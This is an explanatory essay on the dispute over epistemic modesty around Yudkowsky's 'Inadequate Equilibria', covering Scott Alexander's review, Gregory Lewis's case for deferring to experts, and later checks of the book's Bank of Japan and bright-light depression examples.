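# Scott Alexander's Review of "Inadequate Equilibria" and the Dispute over Epistemic Modesty

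## What did Yudkowsky's book claim, and have its two main examples held up?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria*, a short book from late 2017, is about when a person can expect to know better, or do better, than experts and institutions. Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence and decision theory and works at a small non-profit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that this depends on how well the institution in question works, and that general self-doubt is a poor guide to it. In *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Gregory Lewis (2017) argued for nearly the opposite policy, that people should usually set their own views aside and follow an idealized consensus of experts. Lewis is a physician active in effective altruism, a movement of donors and researchers who look for ways to do the most good per dollar. Scott Alexander (2017), a psychiatrist, reviewed Yudkowsky's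 book in *Book Review*, published on his blog, Slate Star Codex. He liked its account of institutional failure but objected to its attack on modesty.

The three texts appeared within about five weeks. Yudkowsky began posting chapters at the end of October 2017. Lewis posted his essay on 29 October, so it can't be a reply to the whole book, and Alexander's review followed on 30 November. The blog post *Epistemic modesty* (2017) also grew out of the book. After finishing it, its author found that Lewis had made very similar points a few days earlier.

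An example from the book's first chapter illustrates the terms used in the dispute. A doctor tells a patient to eat less and exercise, while some economics bloggers recommend the Shangri-La Diet, which involves eating large amounts of flavorless, high-calorie food at set times of day. The patient's *credence* in the diet is the probability she gives to its working. She can stay on the *object level*, with the evidence about appetite and weight, and form an *inside view*, a judgment based on the details of the case. Or she can take an *outside view* and ask how often people who trust bloggers over their doctors turn out to be right. Those people are her *reference class*, and the answer depends heavily on whom she includes in it. If the doctor is more likely than she is to be right about diets, he is her *epistemic superior*. A friend who is exactly as likely as she is to be right is her *epistemic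 peer*.

Suppose she gives the diet a 70 percent chance on her own judgment alone, and 15 percent after taking the doctor's opinion into account. The 15 percent is her *all-things-considered credence*. *Epistemic modesty* means giving other people's opinions great weight in that figure and one's own no special weight. *Meta-rationality* is skill at judging how reliable one's own thinking is compared with theirs. Yudkowsky criticizes something looser, which he calls *modest epistemology*. He means a family of arguments that, roughly, you can't expect to manage what people don't usually manage, since you may just be flattering yourself.

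### Efficient, inexploitable, inadequate

Yudkowsky is as humble as anyone about stock prices, and doesn't think he can forecast a 5 percent move in Microsoft shares over two months. Hedge funds hire people with physics doctorates to look for pricing errors, pay them more when they beat the market, and quickly find out who was right. Anyone who spots an error can trade on it, and the trade pushes the price toward the correct level. So an amateur who believes he has found an underpriced share has to assume that all these people missed it. The usual comparison is with a $20 bill that has lain on the floor of Grand Central Station for a week, which must have something wrong with it.

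In the narrow sense used here, a price is "efficient" relative to you if you can't predict its average change, even if you know it is about to move sharply. For example, a share might have a 30 percent chance of rising $10, a 20 percent chance of falling $15 and a 50 percent chance of staying put. The expected change is 0.3 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 0, so you can't expect to profit by trading it.

Outside the stock market, the same reasoning soon leads to false conclusions. Alexander applies it to American health care. If hospitals charged too much, the argument goes, some entrepreneur would have opened cheaper ones and become very rich. Nobody has, so hospitals don't charge too much. Yudkowsky addresses this problem by distinguishing ideas that the word "efficient" tends to blur together.

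House prices can be plainly too high without anyone being able to profit from it. A trader who expects a share to fall can borrow it, sell it, and buy it back after the fall (short-selling), but nobody can do that with a particular house. In Yudkowsky's example, 20,000 optimists bid for the 10,000 houses on sale in a boom town, and the fund managers who expect a crash can only stay away. This market is inefficient, because the fall is predictable, but it is also *inexploitable*, because an outsider who sees the error can't make money by correcting it. Underpriced houses are rare, though, because any investor can buy one.

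*Inadequacy* concerns what gets done, whereas efficiency concerns prices. A system is inadequate when it fails to make valuable improvements that would take little money or effort. Any such judgment has to specify a rate, such as lives saved per dollar or new treatments per hour of research. Yudkowsky thinks most badly inadequate systems are also inexploitable. The people inside them compete hard for money, publications and prestige, and a newcomer with a better idea has to win that competition before anyone will act on the idea. An outsider can therefore be right about a failure and still be unable to get rich from it or fix it, though he can sometimes use the knowledge at home.

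### Why failures last

The book traces lasting failure to three causes. One is that the people who decide may gain nothing by deciding well. Alexander illustrates this with a central banker who must choose between tight money (creating little) and loose money (creating a lot). The banker's colleagues regard tight money as the responsible choice, so they forgive him if it fails, but not if loose money does. Alexander made up the payoffs and gave no probabilities. The probabilities in the table are also made up, to show how the incentive works.

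| Policy | Payoff in a boom | Payoff in a slump | Chance of a boom | Banker's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight money | +10 | 0 | 30% | 3 |
| Loose money | +10 | −10 | 60% | 2 |

Tight money gives the banker an expected payoff of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3. Loose money gives him 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. He picks tight money, although loose money makes a boom twice as likely. With these payoffs, he would prefer loose money only if its chance of producing a boom were above 65 percent, or above 50 percent if tight money were certain to fail.

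This explains how a central bank could go on being wrong, but it isn't evidence that any central bank *was* wrong. One can draw up a similar table for almost any institution after the fact. Yudkowsky concedes that with a little less self-skepticism, it becomes trivial to argue that just about anything is inadequate.

Knowledge may also fail to reach the people who could act on it. Some babies can't digest food and need nutrients through a vein. For decades the standard American formula took all its fat from soybean oil, and many of the babies suffered liver and brain damage or died. Yudkowsky cites a trial of babies whose livers soybean oil had already harmed. Of the 49 who stayed on it, 18 died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 4 of the 42 who switched to fish oil. A few doctors understood the problem, but to everyone else they sounded like any other people with a cause. Alexander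 guesses that of perhaps 10,000 affected parents, a tenth look for information, and a tenth of those can tell this worry from the false ones about vaccines. That leaves a hundred people, too few to sway a federal agency. In July 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the fish-oil product, Omegaven, for children with liver disease from intravenous feeding. The approval supports Yudkowsky on the medicine, though it also means the deadlock ended within a year of his book.

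People may also be stuck with a bad system because nobody benefits from being the first to leave. Sellers advertise on Craigslist, a classified ads site, because the buyers are there, and the buyers come for the sellers. A rival site with user ratings might suit all of them better, but whoever moved first would find nobody to trade with. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, in which each person is making the best move available given what the others are doing. Yudkowsky sees much of academic research this way. A project needs a researcher, who wants citations, and a funder, who wants prestige. An altruistic researcher acting alone finds no funder, and an altruistic funder acting alone finds no qualified researcher. A single determined person can often get around one broken part of a system, but getting around two is much harder.

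### The Bank of Japan

Yudkowsky's two main examples come from his own life. In one he thought he knew better than a central bank, and in the other he tried to do better than the medical system.

He had written in the draft of a report that Japan's monetary policy was deranged, because the Bank of Japan was creating too little money. A friend asked how he could claim to know this, given that an aging population or heavy regulation might explain the slump just as well. Yudkowsky had not worked out the economics himself. He had read economists' blogs, Scott Sumner's in particular, and judged whose arguments and predictions were holding up. Sumner, for his part, thought well of the pupil. Writing on Econlib (2017), he called a dialogue by Yudkowsky "probably the best single introduction to the market monetarist way of thinking" on the blogs. (Market monetarists want central banks to steer total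 spending in the economy and to take market forecasts seriously.)

The Bank of Japan changed course in 2013, when its new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, set out to double the money supply. According to Yudkowsky, real growth (growth after inflation) immediately came to 2.3 percent, where the trend had been falling, and the old policy had cost trillions of dollars. Alexander repeated the story without checking it and added that Yudkowsky's view had since become the consensus.

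Five years later, Matthew Barnett (2023) compared the claim with official data in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*. Real output had not been falling before 2013, apart from the drop in the Great Recession. It grew by about 2.0 percent that year, but Barnett saw no change in the trend after Kuroda took over and no large effect on unemployment. The bank was aiming for 2 percent inflation but got no sustained inflation until 2022. Prices jumped briefly in April 2014, which he attributes to a rise in sales tax. Barnett criticized the evidence Yudkowsky had offered but did not say that the bank should have printed less money.

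Sumner replied that "trillions" did seem excessive, since more money raises output only until wages and prices adjust. But he thought the policy had worked over that shorter period. Japanese shares rose as if investors expected growth, and unemployment fell well below its level in the small boom of 2006. Growth also held up better after the 2014 tax increase than after the one in the 1990s. All this happened while the working-age population was growing much more slowly than before, which should have slowed growth. He thought Barnett had shown that Yudkowsky *might* be wrong. Barnett roughly agreed and allowed that a modest benefit over several years was plausible, but he didn't think readers would have taken the book to be claiming a modest benefit.

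Others defended Yudkowsky by saying that the bank never went far enough. Income per head grew about 1 percent a year from 2013 to 2021, and one commenter said the theory called for something like 4 percent. This defense has some merit, since a bank that misses its inflation target for nine years has arguably not tried the policy. But it also weakens Yudkowsky's example. He had presented 2013 as the rare case in which a government took his advice and got the result he predicted. If the bank never really took the advice, the case can't show that the advice worked. Barnett added that if the problem was costing trillions, even a partial fix should have had a clear effect.

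A commenter on the book's first chapter noted that Japan's output per working-age adult grew 1.4 percent a year between 1992 and 2007, against 2.0 percent in the United States. Over fifteen years that gap compounds to about 9 percent. For an economy of around $5 trillion, the cumulative shortfall is some $3 trillion, so Yudkowsky's figure isn't absurd. But tight money would have to account for most of the gap, and the American growth rate is measured up to the top of a financial bubble.

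The later record is consistent with a modest effect. Inflation passed 2 percent in 2022, but in large part because imports cost more and the yen was weak. The Bank of Japan ended negative interest rates in March 2024. That December it published a review of its policies since the 1990s, in which it concluded that the large-scale easing had raised output and prices, though by less than it had expected. The bank is not a neutral judge of its own policies, but its conclusion is close to Sumner's.

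Yudkowsky was probably right that the Bank of Japan should have loosened monetary policy, but wrong about the growth figures he used to show it. He was also taking a side in a dispute between experts, so the example isn't quite a case of an amateur against the experts. Prominent economists, including Ben Bernanke, had criticized the bank for years, and Japanese governments had pressed it to create more money. Yudkowsky himself describes picking a side in such a dispute as far easier than making an original contribution to a field.

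### More light for winter depression

The other example concerns his wife, Brienne, who had severe seasonal affective disorder, a depression that comes back every winter. The standard treatment is a light box, a bright lamp that the patient sits close to each morning. She tried one for an hour a day and it didn't help, but time in Chile during the southern summer did. Yudkowsky reasoned that she might need more light than the box gave, so he hung 130 LED bulbs around their home for about $600. He reports that her symptoms mostly went away in the winter of 2015, and partly in the next one, when she spent most of her time under fewer lights. He said he would be "moderately surprised" if the method worked reliably for other patients, but he expected it to work often enough to be worth trying in severe cases that resist treatment.

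This story contains a medical claim, that more light helps some people whom light boxes haven't helped, and a claim about research, that nobody had bothered to find out. Yudkowsky had searched online and later leafed through a used $6 book on the disorder, and found no test of the idea.

Researchers had come fairly close. Sandkühler, Brochhagen and colleagues (2022) tested the idea in *100,000 lumens to treat seasonal affective disorder*, and the preprint of that paper lists four earlier studies that treated winter depression in brightly lit rooms. In one randomized trial, *Light room therapy effective in mild forms of seasonal affective disorder*, 13 of 24 people improved by at least half, against none of 24 in the control condition. Patients in the earlier light-room studies had to travel to a clinic or similar place, and stayed for two hours at most. The brightness ranged from 1,100 to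 4,300 lux (lux measures the light that falls on a surface), and Yudkowsky puts his apartment at roughly 2,000. Nobody had lit a patient's own home all day, or compared a bright room with a light box. Sandkühler and colleagues suspect this was because that much light was too expensive until recently. If the reason was cost rather than bad incentives, the gap is little evidence about whether medical research is broken. Yudkowsky had hedged here as well, writing that it wouldn't surprise him in the least if some researcher somewhere had published on brighter light.

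Sandkühler and colleagues took the idea for their own trial from Yudkowsky's book, and he helped them raise money and contributed to the early design. They recruited 62 patients in the winter of 2020–21 and randomly assigned them to one of two treatments. Thirty got strings of 40 to 70 very bright bulbs for a room at home and were asked to spend at least six hours a day there. The other 32 got a standard light box and were asked to sit 20 centimeters from it for 30 minutes each morning. Both treatments ran for four weeks, at least five days a week, and nobody dropped out after starting.

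Both groups improved by about the same amount. On a 29-item symptom questionnaire, where the average patient began at 27 points, the bright-room group improved by 11.6 points (95 percent interval 8.5 to 14.7) and the light-box group by 13.2 (9.8 to 16.7). About a fifth of each group reached remission. The trial was a pilot, too small to distinguish the treatments' effects, and the researchers ran no significance test on the difference. Based on the spreads they report, the gap of 1.7 points in favor of the box has a 95 percent interval from roughly 3 points in favor of the bright room to 6 in favor of the box. The trial therefore rules out little more than a dramatic advantage for bright rooms in ordinary patients, at least at the brightness it achieved.

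Brightness complicates the comparison. The bulbs gave off more than fifty times as much light as the box, but they hung much farther from the patient, so only about 1,400 to 1,800 lux reached the eye on average, against 10,000 from a box at the correct distance. Within the bright-room group, patients who got more light improved more, by about 4 points for each doubling. Sandkühler and colleagues think this suggests that a brighter version would beat the box. It may, but the evidence is an exploratory analysis of 30 people whose light levels depended on the size of their rooms and where they hung the bulbs, rather than on random assignment.

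There was no placebo group either, which matters in a disorder where many people improve anyway. According to *BioClock* (2025), the protocol of a newer light-therapy trial, an earlier study of 96 patients found remission in 61 percent of those given bright light and 32 percent of those given dim light. Bright light has beaten dim light in such studies, so a reasonable guess, though not established, is that the rooms had some real benefit too.

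None of this tests Yudkowsky's claim, which was about a woman for whom a light box had already failed. The trial did not select such people, and it excluded anyone who had used light therapy in the previous four months, which would have kept out patients who had just tried a box without success. Two treatments can do equally well on average and still help different people. Testing the claim would require recruiting patients for whom a properly used box had failed, giving half of them a bright room, and leaving the other half with the box or a dim lamp. Without such a trial, the evidence for the medical claim is mostly Brienne's two winters, plus online reports from a few patients who say bright rooms helped them much more than a box did. Her recovery was weaker in the second winter, when she had less light, which fits the theory but would also be expected if an early burst of hope had worn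 off.

Giordano, Longo and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of Collimated Light Therapy for Seasonal Affective Disorder*, plan another comparison with the standard box, using lamps that fill a room with parallel beams, as sunlight does. They report no results yet. Their entry rules closely follow those of the first trial, including the requirement of four months without light therapy.

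## Why did the book reject modesty, and what did Scott Alexander object?

Even if Yudkowsky was right about Japan, his friend's question still needs an answer, because someone who sides with bloggers against a central bank feels just as sure when he is wrong. A defender of modesty concludes that this confidence is weak evidence, and that such a person should ask how often people in his position turn out to be right. Yudkowsky thinks this is bad advice as a general policy, and he spends much of the later part of his book explaining why.

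He starts by asking how he would design a brain, knowing that it would have flaws. He would have it spend most of its time on object-level questions, such as Japanese interest rates or which fats a sick baby can tolerate. It would spend less time on how reliable various people are, itself included, and would judge its own failings by the same standard as everyone else's. It would also track how often people were right, and trust them more if they did better than it expected.

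So Yudkowsky does defer, but to particular people who have earned it. His main example is Anna Salamon, a colleague who later ran the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills. They wanted to teach people to ignore sunk costs, meaning money or effort already spent that shouldn't affect what one does next. He wanted to write a careful script for the leaders of local discussion groups. She wanted to improvise a class with some volunteers and see what happened. He answered that he already expected an improvised class to fail, so he wouldn't learn much from watching it fail. They spent a couple of months on the script, but when an experienced group leader tried it, it failed miserably by Yudkowsky's own account.

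He was surprised that Salamon had heard and understood his reasons and still disagreed, even though he had seemed to be the one thinking more clearly by his usual ways of judging. He needs no special rule to defer to a physicist about photons, but in this case his meta-rationality had turned out to be no better than hers. Since then he has hesitated to disagree with her once she has heard him out. He treats the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly, though he had once confidently advised him, at least in his own mind, to leave academia.

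Yudkowsky adds that a rule of following whoever had the better track record would have favored him over Salamon. A commenter on the chapter objected that a modest person would have trusted neither of them and gone to an experienced teacher. That seems right, but somebody would still have had to choose the expert. Another commenter listed math teachers, university lecturers, and the psychologists who study biases but say they know little about how to correct them as candidates.

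### Aumann's theorem

The Salamon story draws on a theorem that the mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976. It concerns two people who start with the same probabilities for everything and revise them correctly as they learn different things. If their probabilities for some claim are common knowledge, meaning that each person knows both numbers, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end, then the two probabilities must be equal. This holds even if the two people never show each other their evidence.

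For example, say both start at 50 percent on whether a drug works. She sees a result that is four times as likely if the drug works, and goes to 80 percent. He sees a separate result that is twice as likely if it doesn't, and goes to 33 percent. When they exchange numbers, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was. Together the two results give odds of 4 × ½, or 2 to 1, so both move to 67 percent, rather than to the average of their estimates, 57 percent. If each had independently reached 70 percent, they would both end up at 84 percent.

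Real people are not perfect reasoners, but the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson extended the result to weaker assumptions. In *Why Be Contrarian?*, his review of Yudkowsky's book, Hanson (2017) says that two people should not be able to foresee their disagreements if they are trying to be accurate, understand how disagreement works, and know this about each other. This holds even if they have different information and make different errors. Someone who can predict that the other person's next estimate will be higher than their own should already have raised theirs.

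Yudkowsky concedes that if he and a trusted peer fully understand each other's positions and still differ, at least one of them has made a mistake. But he denies that people should therefore aim at agreement. Aumann's ideal reasoners agree as a by-product of each following their own evidence, which includes what the other thinks. He compares this to an all-knowing mind, which would give nearly every claim a probability close to 0 or 1, although people don't become more knowledgeable by pushing their own probabilities toward 0 or 1.

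The theorem also requires people to start with the same probabilities, and as one commenter pointed out, honest and rational people might not. Even when they do, the theorem doesn't identify who made the mistake. A person with no particular reason to think the other side made it should presumably move a good way toward the other side's view. Yudkowsky thinks he often has such a reason, because he has studied probability and practiced avoiding known biases, and most people haven't.

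### Rule M and the sleeping reader

He suspects that modest arguments depend on forbidding reasons of that kind, a prohibition he calls "Rule M". One example of a very broad class is everyone who believes that his own way of forming beliefs is better than average. It includes people who trust the Bible, the Quran or Bayes's rule (the formula for revising probabilities on new evidence). The class as a whole is wrong at some average rate, and most of its members consider themselves exceptions. Under Rule M, each member must assume that he is wrong at that rate, and he may not ask how often the people who use Bayes's rule are wrong.

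Yudkowsky then applies the rule to dreaming. Dreamers usually think they are awake, so they belong to the class of people who think so. If a person sleeps eight hours a day and believes throughout that he is awake, he is right for 16 of every 24 hours, or 67 percent of the time. Under Rule M, you should then conclude that there is a 33 percent chance you are asleep right now. You can't cite how steady and detailed the room looks, because a dreamer could make the same claim. The figure is too high because nobody dreams all night, but even with two hours of dreaming it would be 2 in 18, or 11 percent, which is still unreasonable.

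Ordinary probability theory lets you use the details of your experience. If you start with the same odds of 2 to 1 that you are awake, and an experience this steady is a hundred times as common in waking life as in dreams, the odds become 200 to 1, and the chance that you are asleep falls to about half a percent. Dreamers' failure to reason this way doesn't weaken the evidence for people who are awake. Yudkowsky similarly argues that he can use Bayes's rule to discover that he isn't a rock, even though a rock can't use it to discover that it is one.

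This refutes Rule M, but it doesn't help much in an ordinary dispute. Two people who disagree about monetary policy are both awake, and each can list signs of his own good judgment. Ignoring all such signs is wrong, but any particular reader's signs may still be weak evidence.

Probably no one holds Rule M, either. Yudkowsky wrote it himself because he thought advocates of modesty hadn't formalized their view. The closest to a real adherent is an unnamed acquaintance who suggested that people treat their brains as black boxes, handed out at random, with no reason to think their own box is better than average. The man replied "No. Just no" when Yudkowsky asked him why, in that case, he didn't believe in God as most people do.

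The commenters who spoke up for modesty did not defend the rule either. One thought that modest people recommend self-doubt only to certain people on certain questions, and would distrust such a sweeping principle. Another thought that they settle on a fairly broad group, such as people who have studied the field, and stop there.

Rule M is therefore close to a straw man. Still, Yudkowsky can fairly ask how the moderate defender of modesty chooses which group to defer to, since he has to use his own judgment to choose it. If he may defer to the US National Academy of Sciences, most of whose members don't believe in God, then a believer may defer to his priests.

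### Theodicy and time-shares

Alexander reaches the same difficulty through the first half of the book. *Book Review* reads that half as a theodicy, an explanation of how a world made by a good God can contain evil, with the Invisible Hand of the market in God's place. If somebody always takes an easy gain, like a $20 bill on the ground, nothing should stay bad for long, yet a great deal does. In this reading, Yudkowsky's three causes of institutional failure are the three ways evil enters the world.

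Alexander thinks this part of the book also bears on whom to trust. Whether you should defer to an institution over your own opinion depends on whether it might be failing in a way its clever staff can't fix. But then you have to judge whether it is failing, whether you are good at judging that, and so on.

He has several examples of the outside view at work. His father used to come out of sales presentations for time-shares (part-ownership of a holiday home) convinced that he should buy one immediately. The family reminded him that everyone who bought one regretted it. Eventually he accepted that he was a typical member of the group "people impressed by time-share presentations", and stopped trusting the feeling. This is the outside view at its best, because good salesmen produce the same conviction whether or not the purchase is wise. (Alexander seems to have overstated the regret, though.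 One commenter knew several people who had enjoyed their time-shares for a decade and then sold them at a profit.)

*The Three Christs of Ypsilanti* is about three psychiatric patients who each believed he was Jesus. Each could see that the other two were deluded, but none concluded that he was deluded too. At least two of them had to be wrong, which by itself would leave each man a one-in-three chance of being right. His chance is much lower because hardly anybody is Jesus and he has no better evidence than the other two. One commenter observed that if three men claimed to be Scott Alexander, one of them might be right, and it would make sense to look at his driver's license.

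Alexander's next example shows the outside view failing. About half of Americans believe in creation, so half of the people in the dispute are wrong, and a believer in evolution should apparently give himself even odds of being right. If he answers that the best biologists agree with him, a creationist can answer that the most pious people and the best scholars of Genesis agree with creationists. Both then belong to the group of people who think their side is better qualified to judge, and half of that group is wrong too.

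Alexander thinks a person may sometimes simply refuse this argument. But he also describes telling people that most voters have a skewed view of politics because they rely on biased media. His listeners agree enthusiastically, but when he adds that they should therefore be less sure of their own politics, they explain that they get their facts from Vox, a left-leaning news site, and that Vox uses real statistics.

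The Vox reader and the believer in evolution both claim that their sources are better than the other side's. One has to look at fossils and genes to see why that claim is justified for evolution, so Yudkowsky's advice to spend most of one's time on the object level works well there. It may also be the right advice for the Vox reader. One commenter thought the Vox reader's real trouble was that he had no beliefs about the facts, only a sense of which side Vox was on.

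### Alexander's objections

Alexander calls the book's treatment of modesty "basically a hit job on Outside Viewing". No reply by Yudkowsky has turned up, but several readers defended the book in the review's comments, and the book itself suggests some answers.

One of Alexander's objections is to the test Yudkowsky sets for modesty. Yudkowsky wrote that he would take modesty very seriously if he saw a sound formal theory behind it, and saw modest people "accomplishing great deeds through the strength of their diffidence". Alexander replies that modesty is for avoiding blunders, and he counts each time his father doesn't buy a time-share as a success for it. He compares Yudkowsky to someone whose investment guide recommends stocks because Warren Buffett got rich by buying them.

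A hypothetical example shows why the test is unfair. Suppose 100 people each back an idea that the experts consider hopeless. Five of them make $300,000 each and the other 95 lose $20,000 each. The gains total $1.5 million and the losses $1.9 million, so the group loses an average of $4,000 per person. Yet everyone in the group who did something impressive did it by ignoring the experts.

Yudkowsky could answer that excessive modesty has hidden victims as well. He mentions someone who liked physics but was training to be a nurse because nursing was sure to work out. Qiaochu Yuan, a commenter, thought Alexander had missed the worry that modesty stops people from doing anything interesting. Much of Yudkowsky's practical advice is just to try things where failure would do little harm, such as going to a single job interview.

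That advice is sound, but a modest person can follow it too. If curing Brienne's depression was worth more than $6,000 to the couple, a 10 percent chance of success was enough to justify spending $600 on bulbs. Someone could have deferred heavily to psychiatrists, concluded that the bulbs had a 10 percent chance of working, and still ordered them.

Alexander also objects to the book's psychology. Yudkowsky attributes the appeal of modesty partly to "anxious underconfidence", an excessive fear of trying and failing, and partly to "status regulation", an urge to slap down people who reach above their place. He says he doesn't feel this urge himself. Alexander brings up John, who has never taken a math class and claims to have settled P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science. People who ignore John's proof aren't protecting anybody's rank. Perhaps, Alexander suggests, they are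 using a rule of thumb that is right a lot of the time, and in other cases they misapply it. (He later called the example "my unfair hostile reductio ad absurdum" and edited the passage, since Yudkowsky dislikes mathematical cranks as much as anyone.)

Both explanations could be true, since people can enforce a useful rule for bad reasons. Yudkowsky's best evidence is that people who attempt too much get scolded far more often than people who attempt too little, even though overconfidence and underconfidence are equally mistakes. But a more mundane explanation is that overconfident people waste other people's money and attention, while timid people mostly hurt themselves.

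A better test is what happens when the outsider's work is good. In 1913 the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy received a letter full of theorems from Srinivasa Ramanujan, an unknown clerk in Madras. Hardy studied them, saw that they were remarkable and brought Ramanujan to England. Someone using a rule of thumb can respond this way, but someone guarding the social order would presumably have minded the letter more once he saw how good it was. Yudkowsky offers little evidence of the second reaction. His readers were split. One commenter found the status chapter somewhere between incomprehensible and wrong, and another said he strongly felt the urge it describes.

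Alexander's third objection is about who the advice is for. Yudkowsky tells his readers that if the average person on the street were like them, the world would look very different, so they needn't move toward average opinion. He promises to withdraw the claim if more than 30 percent of the world's population reads the book. Alexander accepts that the readers are probably unusual, but he likens the argument to a guide that tells its owner he is great at investing and should buy lots of stocks, in a package marked "Deliver only to Warren Buffett". In the comments he explained that he didn't doubt Yudkowsky's ability, but wanted to know how Yudkowsky could *know* he was qualified to write the chapter, and how a reader could know to believe him.

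The book already contains part of Yudkowsky's answer. Programmers have a saying that no language will make it hard to write bad code, and he thinks the same is true of advice about thinking. Crackpots can misuse any such advice, so it makes little sense to design it around them. That's fair, but it doesn't help a reader who wonders whether he is a crackpot himself.

A commenter called Benito had a better answer, also drawn from the book: make bets and keep track of them. Buffett doesn't have to guess whether the package is for him, because he can look at his returns. But a convincing record takes a long time to build. Someone who makes ten even-odds bets by flipping a coin has about a 5 percent chance of winning at least eight, so about five of every hundred readers with no skill will think they have a gift. The economist David Friedman wrote in the comments that he bought Apple stock soon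 after the Macintosh came out, because he thought investors didn't understand graphical interfaces, and later bought Microsoft stock for a related reason. Both bets paid off, but he still didn't think he had made enough of them to be confident in his judgment. Many questions, such as whether string theory is true, won't have a result to bet on for decades.

Commenters on the book also disagreed about whether the typical reader needs encouragement. One pointed out that if half of a group is 90 percent sure of something and the other half is 90 percent sure of the opposite, they are right half the time and badly overconfident on average. Another replied that Yudkowsky was talking about the effective altruists and rationalists he meets, who in his experience are too timid. Yudkowsky estimates that about 90 percent of the advice he gives in person is to be less underconfident. But people who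 ask for advice before trying something may well be more timid than the people who read his book.

### Hanson's two books

Hanson thought that Yudkowsky had written two books, "tied perhaps by a mood affiliation". He praised the larger one, on broken institutions, and thought the smaller one, on disagreement, largely failed. His argument depends on how often Yudkowsky expects a reader to beat the experts. The reader might improve on his civilization's knowledge perhaps once or twice in a lifetime, if at all, after years of work. He might put together something better than the official advice, for his own use, about once a year. And he might pick the right side in a dispute between experts in many cases.

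Broken institutions explain the yearly success. Road signs sometimes send drivers the long way round because local residents want less traffic, so a driver with a map can do better. In Hanson's view, doctors recommend too much treatment and investment advisers too much trading. But everyone could agree about these failures, and they give no one reason to expect to pick the right side when experts disagree. For that, Hanson notes, you have to be more meta-rational than the experts in the dispute, not just the general public.

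Yudkowsky lists signs of good judgment, such as knowing Bayes's rule and having practiced against biases. Hanson objects that Yudkowsky offers no evidence that people with these signs are more often right, or right by enough to justify the disagreements he has in mind. In a companion essay, Yudkowsky notes that for any given bias, around 10 percent of undergraduates don't show it in the laboratory, and says that joining them doesn't seem very hard. But a person has to avoid many biases at once. If the biases were independent, only one student in a thousand would avoid three of them. They probably aren't independent, so the true share is likely higher, but the 10 percent figure alone isn't enough to calculate it.

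Yudkowsky does offer some help with picking a side, such as distrusting one that ignores its own experimental results. The two halves of the book are also more closely connected than Hanson acknowledges. If central bankers are penalized for recommending loose money, their agreement on tight money is weaker evidence than it looks. Hanson grants that cynics may do better than average for reasons like this. But a reason to discount one side isn't by itself a reason to believe the other. In Yudkowsky's worked example, Japan, he probably chose the right side but still got the growth figures wrong.

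Hanson makes one large exception, for people trying for a major advance. They should assume they are better than average, at least within their own subject, because they won't get anywhere without questioning the usual accounts. But this is a rule for working on a problem, and following it doesn't make their conclusions more likely to be true. Everyone else should keep asking whether they have missed signs that they are *less* meta-rational than the people they disagree with.

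Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, liked the book even more than Alexander did, but in *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky* he questioned how often its account of incentives is needed. Recalling his own struggles with bureaucracies, he estimated that about two thirds of the time the problem was one person who could have solved it without burdening anyone and chose not to. One of Alexander's commenters suspected that there usually is a burden, if only fifteen minutes of work or the risk of having to explain oneself to a boss. The commenter may be right, but an outsider can't see burdens that small. If Aaronson is even half right, an outsider who studies an institution's incentives will often fail to find where it has gone wrong, and will have to look into the particular case.

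## Is Gregory Lewis right that one should defer to experts?

Lewis doesn't object to investigating the particular case, but he thinks it should rarely change your final opinion by much. He argues that in virtually all cases, the credences of your epistemic peers and superiors should dominate your all-things-considered credence. Your own conviction should count no more than one peer's and less than a superior's. He compares a layman's brain to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock, since you learn practically nothing more about the time from the sundial once you have read the clock.

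Lewis suggests finding the people best placed to answer a question, believing them if they agree, and having little confidence in any answer if they don't, however convincing one side seems. For example, an introductory economics course teaches a seemingly decisive argument against the minimum wage, that employers will fire anyone whose work is worth less than the minimum. Yet a poll of 38 economists found them fairly evenly split on whether the minimum wage puts low-skilled workers out of work, and leaning in favor of it overall. They all know the introductory argument, so they presumably also know something the student doesn't.

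One commenter pointed out that Lewis claims both that peers deserve equal weight and that most people have peers and superiors whom they can identify. Someone could accept the first claim and still ignore everybody by deciding that nobody is his peer.

### Adam, Beatrice and the oak

The argument for equal weight starts with two people, Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good judges of trees. They disagree about whether a certain tree is an oak. They tell each other everything they have noticed, and afterward Adam's credence is 0.8 and Beatrice's is 0.4. Oliver knows nothing about trees, but he knows that the other two are equally reliable, so he averages their credences to get 0.6. Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should do the same. The shape of the leaves persuades Adam but not Beatrice. Neither can understand the other's reaction, and each is equally likely to be the one making the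 mistake.

Suppose they have the same argument about 10,000 trees, and 6,000 turn out to be oaks. We can score each credence by its squared distance from the truth, counting an oak as 1 and any other tree as 0, so that lower scores are better. Oliver's average score is 0.24, while Adam and Beatrice each score 0.28. By choosing 6,000, we assume that Adam and Beatrice err equally in opposite directions, but people who know they are peers have no reason to expect anything else.

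Lewis argues that Adam's 0.8 already includes what he knows about leaves, so moving to 0.6 does not set that knowledge aside, though it may seem to. If Adam then drifts back to 0.7 because the leaves still look convincing, he counts his own judgment twice, giving it three quarters of the weight and Beatrice's one quarter. He would score 0.25 over the 10,000 trees.

The philosopher Adam Elga had already defended equal weight with a different argument. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) imagines two friends who judge a long series of horse races without ever learning the results. Suppose one of them is 70 percent confident of being right each time they disagree. After 100 disagreements, she would conclude that she had been right about 70 times and her friend about 30, which would make her much the better judge, even though she had learned only that they disagreed.

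### How much a crowd helps

The case for averaging gets stronger with more people. If each person's guess typically misses by *s*, and the errors are independent, the average of *n* guesses typically misses by *s*/√*n*. Averaging ten guesses cuts the error to about a third, and averaging a hundred cuts it to a tenth. This is why the average guess at the number of sweets in a jar is usually closer to the truth than nearly all the individual guesses.

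Experts' errors are correlated, though, because experts read the same textbooks and use the same data. Let *r* be the correlation between any two people's errors, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). The average then misses by *s*√(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

| Number of people | Error if *r* = 0 | Error if *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00*s* | 1.00*s* |
| 10 | 0.32*s* | 0.61*s* |
| 100 | 0.10*s* | 0.55*s* |
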